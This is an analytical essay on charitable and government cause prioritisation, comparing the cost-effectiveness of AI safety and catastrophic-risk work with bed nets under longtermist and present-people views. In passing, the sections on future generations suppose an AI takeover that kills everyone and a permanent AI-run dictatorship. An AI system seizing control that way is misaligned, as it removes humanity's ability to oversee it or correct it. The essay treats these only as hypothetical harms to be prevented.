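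Dependence would be a problem even if everyone behaved well, because a crash in AI shares would cut the budgets of most safety groups at once, much as the collapse of FTX did. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading laboratories are to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed. One person he consulted replied that the loss might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true of AI safety, but a malaria programme that had expanded in expectation of money from the same donors would need it just as much.

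## The argument from future generations

In his 2014 memo, Berger made the importance of catastrophic risk depend partly on how much weight a funder gives to future generations. Several philosophers think that equal weight would nearly settle the question. Their argument has five premises:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
2. There could be a very large number of them.
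3. Some catastrophes would prevent their lives, or make those lives permanently worse.
4. We can measurably lower the chance of such a catastrophe.
5. We should do whatever has the highest expected value.

Anyone who accepts all five should probably rank the prevention of existential catastrophe above every health charity, and by a wide margin.

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing existential risk should be utilitarians' priority "number one, two, three and four", ahead of settling space sooner. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If an average star could sustain 10 billion people, each second's delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a minute fraction of the total, while extinction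 would lose all of it. Bostrom reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's Future Fund, generalized the claim in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). The thesis argues that the most important thing in expectation is the general path our descendants follow over the coming millions of years, including how well they live as well as whether they survive. *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, his outline of the project, also acknowledges that if one relaxes his assumptions far enough, the far future matters much less and priorities such as health in poor countries become more pressing.

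Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give the most careful version of the argument. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, more than about a century from now. They defend this view for three decisions, which are how a society spends unrestricted money, how an individual spends it, and which career an individual chooses.

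### What a hundred dollars buys

Greaves and MacAskill compare several ways of spending $100. Their benchmark is bed nets, which saved a life for about $4,000 on GiveWell's figures at the time, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they use three estimates of how many people will live. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity survives on Earth for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century. The two higher estimates give some weight to the possibility that humanity settles space or that there will be conscious digital minds.

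| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI is the only row in the table that beats bed nets in every column, but it has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, while for AI Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. They think both figures are very cautious, but they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence, and they list such cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points in their case.

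Funding has also grown since they wrote that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation focused on the subject, spent under $30 million a year on it. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit more than thirty times that to its AI portfolio in 2026. If returns fall off logarithmically, the next dollar does about a thirtieth as much good as it did then. On the smallest population estimate, $100 would now save about three lives instead of 100, which is still more than a hundred times what bed nets achieve. A critic who wants to overturn the comparison therefore needs to dispute one of its premises.

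### Does it matter when people live?

Economists routinely discount future benefits. Some of their reasons are compatible with the first premise, such as that people may be richer later or may not be alive to receive the benefits. Pure time preference, which counts a person's welfare for less simply because it comes later, does conflict with that premise. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, one life today outweighs about 20,000 lives a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument.

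The usual reply is that when people live matters no more morally than where they live. Nearly all moral philosophers agree, according to Greaves and MacAskill, though in one survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38 per cent endorsed a zero rate. A subtler objection is that people may owe more to their contemporaries, much as parents owe more to their own children. That seems right to some degree, but people would have to discount future strangers extremely heavily to cancel numbers like those in the table, and few people who feel this partiality would go that far.

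### Lives prevented and lives made worse

The third premise covers two kinds of harm. One is extinction, which harms future people only if happy lives that never happen are a loss. A person-affecting view denies that they are, because it holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Many people find this natural, since people don't usually grieve for the children that a couple decided not to have.

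On a person-affecting view, the trillions of later lives don't count towards the case for preventing extinction. Extinction would still kill everyone alive, and *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* observes that 7.6 billion premature deaths would be reason enough for most people to want to prevent it. Bostrom granted in 2003 that extinction would then be a problem roughly as important as poverty and disease, unless people alive today had some chance of living to enjoy the settled universe themselves.

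Greaves and MacAskill reply that some catastrophes would make life worse for a huge future population without preventing it from existing. One of their examples is a worldwide AI-enabled dictatorship whose leader hands control to a machine successor that never dies and never changes its goals. People will be born whether or not such a regime takes power, so preventing it would improve the lives of whoever is born.

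This is a good reply, but it depends on the same people existing in both futures. Policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, so within a few generations the two futures would contain different people, and nobody in the bad future would have been better off in the good one. On the strictest person-affecting views, neither future is then worse. Greaves and MacAskill see this as a reason to reject those views. Almost all the expected damage from climate change also falls on people whose existence depends on climate policy, and it would be odd to conclude that governments owe them nothing.

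The reply also works less well for an AI takeover that kills everybody. Greaves and MacAskill count the machines left behind as part of the future population because they might well be conscious. For someone who doubts that, the takeover is an ordinary extinction, and the person-affecting objection applies fully. A person-affecting longtermist therefore has more reason to work against permanent dictatorship than against asteroids or pandemics, and this priority already moves them towards governance.

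Another common view, which Mogensen describes in *What does the future ask of us?*, is that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding one with a life not worth living makes it worse. He thinks one can still argue from this view, given some further assumptions, that the long-run future is overwhelmingly important. But a long future would then matter mainly for the misery it might contain.

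### Whether influence lasts

Most effects of most actions fade. A new well helps a village for a few decades, but a century later the villagers probably live much as they would have without it. If all effects fade quickly enough, it doesn't matter how large the future is, because nobody alive today can influence it.

Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They answer it by pointing to persistent states, which tend to last an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the obvious example, and a regime run by an immortal machine might be another. If the world will soon settle into one of these states, and our actions change the odds of which one, then their effect doesn't wash out.

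The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled how the potential value of the future grows the further ahead one looks, while the predictable effect of a present action on it shrinks. He supposes that in every period there is some chance of an event that cancels the difference an action made, such as a later disaster that would have destroyed humanity anyway. If people spread through space in all directions at a fixed speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and this growth can outpace a slow loss of influence for a very long time. If they stay on one planet, the result depends on how often the cancelling events happen. In his results, the case for longtermism looks robust for someone willing to bet on a small chance of enormous expansion, but much weaker for anyone else.

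*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the EA Forum, is more sceptical. It notes that the measurable effects of health programmes decay to nothing within years or decades, and predicts the same for efforts against extinction. The analogy seems weak, because extinction is permanent, whereas a village without a well can catch up later. But the post is right that longtermists need to show that humanity, if saved from one disaster, would not soon succumb to the next.

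If influence does last, it may last for ordinary charity too. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) make this point with standard models of population in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, and conclude that it is not. They point out that the usual argument assumes the population would partly recover from a catastrophe that left survivors. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars depends on the same assumption. Their working paper became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection of 30 chapters by supporters and critics.

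Suppose instead that each generation only replaces itself. A disaster that kills 1 per cent of people then makes every later generation 1 per cent smaller, and preventing it preserves as much of the future as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The same reasoning applies to bed nets. If $100 spent on them saves 0.025 lives in a world of 8 billion people, it preserves about three trillionths of the population, and so about three trillionths of everyone to come. On the cautious estimate by Greaves and MacAskill, $100 spent on AI safety lowers existential risk by one trillionth, so by longtermist standards the same money would do about three times as much good if spent on bed nets.

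That calculation is fragile. Parents who lose a child often have another, and a population limited by its resources will grow back after a loss. The AI estimate is also meant as a lower bound. Still, the ranking here depends on a demographic question, and two people who agree entirely about the moral importance of future generations could answer it differently.

### Cluelessness

Even lasting effects can't guide our choices if nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In its simple form, any trivial choice, such as when to go shopping, changes which people are eventually born, and so has vast consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel in expectation and can be ignored.

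Cases with specific reasons on both sides are harder. Open Philanthropy hoped that its 2017 grant to OpenAI would make advanced AI safer, but OpenAI became one of the technology's leading developers, and it is still hard to say whether the grant raised or lowered the risk. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to hold that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is plausible for the field as a whole, but a donor has to choose a particular grant. A commenter on *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a short forum defence of the view, similarly objects that even if we know some action in a class has high expected value, we still have to estimate the value of the specific action, allowing for error.

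Greaves and MacAskill also imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could not have foreseen the benefits of science and might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. Modern longtermists may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on the evidence they have, while reserving some probability for possibilities they haven't thought of. This is hard to fault as a rule for rational choice, but it gives no reason to expect modern longtermists to get better results than medieval ones would have.

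Buying bed nets also has long-run effects that donors can't predict. A saved child grows up, works, votes, emits carbon and may have children, and over centuries these indirect effects could easily exceed the direct one. GiveWell's figure leaves out nearly all of them, as do Greaves and MacAskill, who accept that bed nets might turn out to be the best way to improve the far future but doubt it. Unlike the other programme, bed nets have one large benefit that researchers have measured. Donors who care about all consequences still don't know most of the effects of either programme, but the measured benefit gives them a clear reason to prefer the nets if they put extra weight on what is known.

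If every existing programme against catastrophe were too uncertain, a society could still fund research into which ones work, or invest the money and spend it when a good opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think it very hard to show that nothing can be done for the far future. They are probably right, though their argument justifies research and saving more directly than it justifies any programme a donor can fund today.

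### Thorstad's result

David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, grants the ethics and disputes the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. In every century there is the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe, and after a catastrophe there is no further value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, which gives the expected value of the future:

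v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Many people who work on existential risk think it is high. Ord's estimate for this century is one in six, and Thorstad uses 20 per cent. With r = 0.2, the whole future is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries, far fewer than the 10,000 centuries used in even the lowest population estimate above.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth (f = 0.1), from 20 to 18 per cent, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 0.80 to 0.82. Survival is worth 5v, made up of v for this century and 4v for the centuries after it. The expected value rises from 0.80 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v, so the programme adds 0.1v, or f·v.

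If the risk were 2 per cent instead, the future would be worth 49v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise this to 0.982 × 50v = 49.1v, again a gain of 0.1v. The programme raises the chance of survival by f·r, and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is f·v whatever the level of risk. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it but protects a shorter future. Even abolishing this century's risk would add only v, the value of one century.

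This changes the comparison with bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. If we value survival at five centuries of 10 billion lives each, that money saves an expected 500,000 lives, at $2,000 per life. Their lowest estimate of the future population gave a cost of $1 per life. At $2,000, AI safety is still twice as cost-effective as bed nets, which save a life for $4,000. But if the growth in funding since 2021 has made an extra dollar one-thirtieth as useful, the cost rises to $60,000 per life and bed nets are fifteen times better. These figures are too uncertain to settle where money should go, but they do show that the huge margin in favour of AI safety came from the assumed length of the future.

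Thorstad then tries several changes to the model. If each century's value grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the same 10 per cent cut is worth half a century, and if value grows with the square of time, it is worth four and a half. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century. The gains become very large only if risk is low. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.02 per cent, a 10 per cent cut is worth about 5 million centuries. So, contrary to what most people assume, a person who thinks humanity is fairly safe has a stronger longtermist reason to reduce risk than one who thinks it is in constant danger.

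### The time of perils

Someone who believes the risk is high can still rescue the argument by supposing that it will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the perilous period lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is s per century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r·(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ · v(1 − s)/s

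The first term covers the perilous centuries and can never exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be very large. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1 the programme is worth the following number of centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
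| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument therefore works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very small. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

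Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, becoming more patient and more united. Thorstad objects that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would help. Reducing risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent would be a two-thousandfold drop. But India and China each contain over 17 per cent of the world's population, so a world government would answer to less than six times as many people as either. It would therefore have less than six times as much reason to care about extinction. Compared with the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population, the factor is about 25.

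Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a rational society eventually moves resources into safety and the risk falls. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to let the others pay.

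Space colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes this century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. A superintelligent machine or an engineered pathogen that had overrun the Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the perils by putting a single entity in charge of managing every other risk. People who have moved into AI work probably find this the most natural way for the perils to end. It is also uncomfortable for them, because Greaves and MacAskill fear a dictator holding that kind of permanent authority. If AI ends the perils, how governments and companies handle its arrival may determine whether humanity becomes safe and whether that safe future is worth having.

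Thorstad's objections show that the hypothesis is unproven, but a longtermist doesn't need to prove it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity's surviving another billion years. If someone gives only a 1 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, that case alone contributes 1.6 centuries of expected value, sixteen times the programme's value under constant risk. To dismiss the long-run argument, a sceptic must be nearly certain that no such period of safety is coming, which seems hard to justify. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that other common errors also inflate the value of reducing risk, so the correct figure may still be well below the leading estimates.

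### Small chances of vast gains

This defence of longtermism depends on an unlikely scenario, and the calculation sets no limit on how unlikely it can be. If the safe future is long enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it will outweigh everything else. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently large prize to a guaranteed good.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Greaves and MacAskill regard this problem as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

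A better rule is surprisingly hard to find. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a long series of gambles that starts with a sure benefit. Each gamble has a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before, but a far larger prize. Each step looks like an improvement, yet the series ends with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must refuse some step along the way. That also seems unreasonable, because it means that no increase in the prize, however great, could make up for a tiny drop in probability.

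A more practical reply is that the probabilities may not be so small. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion would have a one in 100,000 or better chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Cyclists wear helmets against a risk of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride, and this isn't considered fanatical. A person who gives $10,000 changes the odds by only about one in ten billion, but any small contribution to a large common effort, such as a vote, is also very unlikely to change the outcome, and people still make them.

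This answers the worry about how little one donor can do, but not the worry about betting on a future that probably won't happen. The two larger population estimates are large because they assume such a future, such as the settlement of the galaxy. Someone who shares the second worry should use the smallest estimate. On that estimate, only the AI row in the first table still beats bed nets, and the evidence for that row is the weakest.

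### From the best outcome to a duty

Some people accept this arithmetic but deny that it creates an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it does when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is modest and acting breaks no serious moral rule. They give the example of Adam, a graduate who could train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher, and they think the considerations that favour donating to AI safety also favour training as a safety researcher.

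One objection is that tiny benefits to a great many people should not add up to outweigh a large benefit to one, such as a child whom a bed net would save. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also excuse people from voting or fighting in a just war, where one person's contribution benefits each other person very little. But they concede in a footnote that nobody in these examples passes up the chance to save many identified lives. A donor who chooses AI over malaria comes closer to doing that, although bed-net charities can't name in advance the children they will save. Three chapters of *Essays on Longtermism* criticise this step from what would be best to what people ought to do.

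The argument is also narrower than its critics sometimes fear. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes the standard case as covering a small set of risks and a small set of choices, at the present level of spending. That case gives Adam a reason to consider AI when he picks a career, but it doesn't apply to most of his other decisions. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) suggests that the case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Governments control far larger budgets than donors and can also make rules, so Adam might do more for the far future by improving one government's policy than by funding anything himself.

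## The argument from people alive today

Many people who work on catastrophic risk think the danger to people alive today is reason enough to spend far more on prevention, regardless of one's views about future generations. Someone who makes this argument can hold a person-affecting view and ignore how long the future might last. They still need the probabilities to be roughly right, and they have less room for error than a longtermist because they are counting billions of lives instead of trillions.

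### A cost-benefit case for governments

Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, an Oxford philosopher, have worked out the case in most detail in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). They apply the test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. A project passes if its benefits, valued at what citizens would pay for them, exceed its cost.

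They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Most of their risk estimates come from Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Such an event would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

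The AI estimate is the largest of the three and, as they admit, the most speculative. Without it, the ten-year risk of death falls to about 0.45 per cent, still several times the risk from cars.

They then estimate that a package of projects for the coming decade would cost about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of it would go to biosecurity, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, and so would work on nuclear risk.

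Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They don't derive this number. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is a modest-sounding judgment, but the rest of the calculation depends on it.

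To put a price on the lives saved, agencies use the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, then together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley start from the low one:

1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points, multiplied by 5/9, lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points.
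2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package's benefits therefore exceed its $400 billion cost. Americans alive in 2025 would receive about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. Using the $11.8 million figure and a 3 per cent discount rate as well raises the ratio above 20. On the cautious assumptions, the cost exceeds the benefits if the package lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

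The pandemic projects are worth funding even without the forecast. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad seems to come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those projects cost. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because there is no record of smaller AI disasters to base a frequency on. But on the cautious assumptions, lowering the ten-year risk by even less than 0.002 percentage points would be enough to justify the $10 billion for AI.

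Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, arrives at much larger sums for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He reasons that a person whose life is worth $10 million should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than a year of American output per head (about $86,000, according to Stanford GSB, 2026). In most of the scenarios he models, a country could justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk even if it placed no value on future generations. He points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

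One per cent of GDP is about $860 per American per year, while the AI item in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $3. The gap seems to arise mostly because Jones estimates what safety would be worth if money could buy it, while Shulman and Thornley budget for the work they think a government could fund now. Jones's answer also depends on how effective the spending is.

### What longtermism would add to government policy

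Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for catastrophe policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and not much more. In their view, a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers to stay away from any slightly dangerous technology, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and fund this by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Under a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

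They also think the ordinary policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Most of the best projects for the far future also pass the ordinary test, and once a government has funded those, the rest achieve less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that an outbreak of that size ends in existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 per cent. Halving either factor removes half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but whether the ordinary policy would achieve almost as much depends on how steep they are, which the example doesn't establish.

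The ordinary policy would mainly lack refuges, well-stocked shelters from which a small group could rebuild civilisation, which would save very few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to want refuges, since governments can count what people are willing to pay to uphold a moral commitment. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask for no more than citizens are willing to pay for, even when lobbying in private, partly out of respect for other citizens' preferences.

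### One basis point

A project that is an excellent use of taxes can still be a poor use of a donation, because donors can save lives for far less elsewhere. American agencies will approve a rule that costs $7 million for each life it saves, while the best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000.

A project that lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, saves 800,000 lives in expectation among 8 billion people (8 billion × 0.0001). Health charities could save the same number for $4 billion, at $5,000 per life. The project therefore does more good per dollar than they do if it costs less than $4 billion.

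Real projects may also fail. The table gives the cost per expected life saved for a $1 billion project, depending on how much risk it would remove if it worked and how likely it is to work.

| Risk removed if it works | Certain to work | 1 chance in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | $125 | $250 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 1 basis point | $1,250 | $2,500 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
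| 0.1 basis points | $12,500 | $25,000 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |

The project has to remove a quarter of a basis point of risk in expectation to match the health charities. It needs a one-in-four chance of success if success would remove one basis point, and a one-in-40 chance if success would remove ten. If success would remove only a tenth of a basis point, the project falls short even if it is certain to succeed.

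A project that might backfire needs even better odds. If it has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one basis point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by one, it lowers the risk by only 0.2 basis points on average. The cost per life saved is then $6,250, which makes bed nets the better use of the donor's money.

Shulman and Thornley's package does badly on this test. On their best guess, it saves at least 25 million people worldwide for $400 billion, or at most $16,000 per life. On their cautious figure, it costs at most $80,000 per life. These figures exclude lives saved in smaller pandemics, which could be many. Still, a package that repays American taxpayers several times over may do less good per dollar than malaria charity. This hardly counts against their advice to governments, since Congress wouldn't otherwise spend the $400 billion on bed nets, but donors can't assume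 the same conclusion applies to them.

### Is longtermism needed at all?

In 2022 several writers urged effective altruists to stop starting with future generations when they explain catastrophic risk. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, argues in *Post 45* (2022) that two claims are enough to make the case. The first is that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and the second is that biological risks have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. Nanda is sceptical of the moral theories behind longtermism but thinks this makes basically no difference to what he should do. He thinks people who distrust expected-value calculations can also agree with him, since they already expect bridges and planes to fail far less often than once in 1,000 times.

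The blogger Scott Alexander made the point more bluntly two months later in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cites a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If that AI goes wrong, it could kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. So he doubts a listener needs to hear about the year 30,000 first, and thinks longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice about what to do. The journalist Matthew Yglesias takes a similar view in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published in Slow Boring.

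Holden Karnofsky is more guarded in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived*, on Cold Takes. He would focus on AI risk even with modest estimates of how many people it affects, mostly because he thinks the risk is very big and very neglected. He is less convinced that anyone should work on such risks if they are very small.

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) objects that Nanda says how large the risks are but doesn't calculate how much anyone can reduce them. If the risk from AI is 1 per cent, a project that removes a hundredth of it removes one basis point, and has to cost less than $4 billion. If the risk is 10 per cent, the low end of Nanda's best guess, the same proportional cut would be worth $40 billion.

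Alexander calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which health charities could save for $30 million. He doubts that anyone faces this choice, because $30 million spent on catastrophic risk should achieve much more than that. In other words, he is confident that reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs much less than $3 billion. Lifland replies that this isn't obvious, since funders in the field have talked about paying up to $1 billion per basis point, and a threefold difference is well within the margin of error.

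The deeper objection is that without future generations, the argument depends entirely on disputed probabilities. In the comments on *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*, the LessWrong copy of Nanda's essay, one reader suggests that his 1 per cent might really be one in a billion. In that case, eliminating the risk would save eight lives in expectation, which a health charity could do for $40,000. Longtermists depend on the same probabilities, but even the smallest population estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use is more than 12,000 times the number of people now alive. If Thorstad is wrong about the length of the future, a longtermist's figures can be off by a factor of thousands and still favour the project, whereas an error of that size would defeat the case for someone who counts only the living.

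### What people think a basis point costs

Lifland collected rough figures that count only people alive today. The table adds the cautious assumption about AI safety that Greaves and MacAskill use. Reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) has to cost less than $4 billion to be more cost-effective than health charities.

| Estimate | Cost of one basis point | Cost per present life |
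|---|---|---|
| Proposed funding bar, cited by Lifland | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI safety, Lifland | $300 million | $375 |
| Biosecurity, Lifland's best guess | $800 million | $1,000 |
| AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| Biosecurity, the paper Lifland starts from | $83 billion | $104,000 |

The highest of these estimates is more than 800 times the lowest, and the break-even price falls in between. They also rely on more guesswork than a table suggests. For AI, Lifland takes an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1 per cent. He then has to assume that the spending lasts 30 years and that the reduction is 1 per cent of Ord's 10 per cent risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, thought tractability was substantially lower than this, given the projects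 available. For biosecurity, Lifland makes the published estimate a hundred times more favourable because the paper called it conservative.

A commenter on Lifland's post pointed out that the funding bar is what someone proposed to pay for a basis point, which doesn't show that anyone can supply one at that price. The researcher who proposed the bar replied that much of it came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking, whereas GiveWell's analyses have years of work behind them. He also said that part of his figure reflected refuges and similar measures, which would not save most people.

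Better evidence will be hard to get. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* explains that a randomised trial is impossible because it would require several copies of the world. Researchers can look at intermediate results, such as whether a government adopted a safety rule, but they still have to guess how much each one lowers the risk.

Most of the figures also date from a time when the field had much less money. One commenter guessed that after the first billion dollars, further donations might do 10 to 100 times less good. Annual spending on AI risk has since grown at least tenfold. If returns are logarithmic, that would raise Lifland's figure of $375 per life to $3,750, which is only slightly better than a health charity. If donations did 100 times less good, they would be much less cost-effective than giving to a health charity.

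Even so, the case for more government spending looks strong, because $7 million per life is an easy standard to meet. For a donor who cares only about people alive today, AI safety and bed nets seem about equally good, and the better choice could depend on the particular grant. For someone choosing a career, personal fit may decide between them.

### What changes without future people

If only present people count, Parfit's war that kills everyone is roughly 1 per cent worse than his war that kills 99 per cent, a difference of about 80 million deaths. Many people seem to think this way until someone asks them about the future. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers prompted respondents to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when researchers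 told them to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's.

The gap between AI and nuclear war is much smaller when only people alive today count. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for nuclear war, a hundredfold difference. But he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent, and if such a war killed 5 billion people, the expected toll would be 250 million. Even if every such AI catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll from AI would be 800 million, about three times as many. Someone who moves from nuclear policy to AI because AI is far more likely to end humanity is therefore giving weight to future generations, whether they realise it or not.

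Some preparations for the aftermath would also be valuable on either view, such as emergency food that kept billions of people alive through a nuclear winter. A refuge for 10,000 people would be valuable mainly to longtermists. If there were a 1 per cent chance of needing it, it would save 100 people in expectation, and a health charity could save that many for $500,000. A longtermist might pay thousands of times as much, because those 10,000 people could be the ancestors of everyone who lives afterwards.

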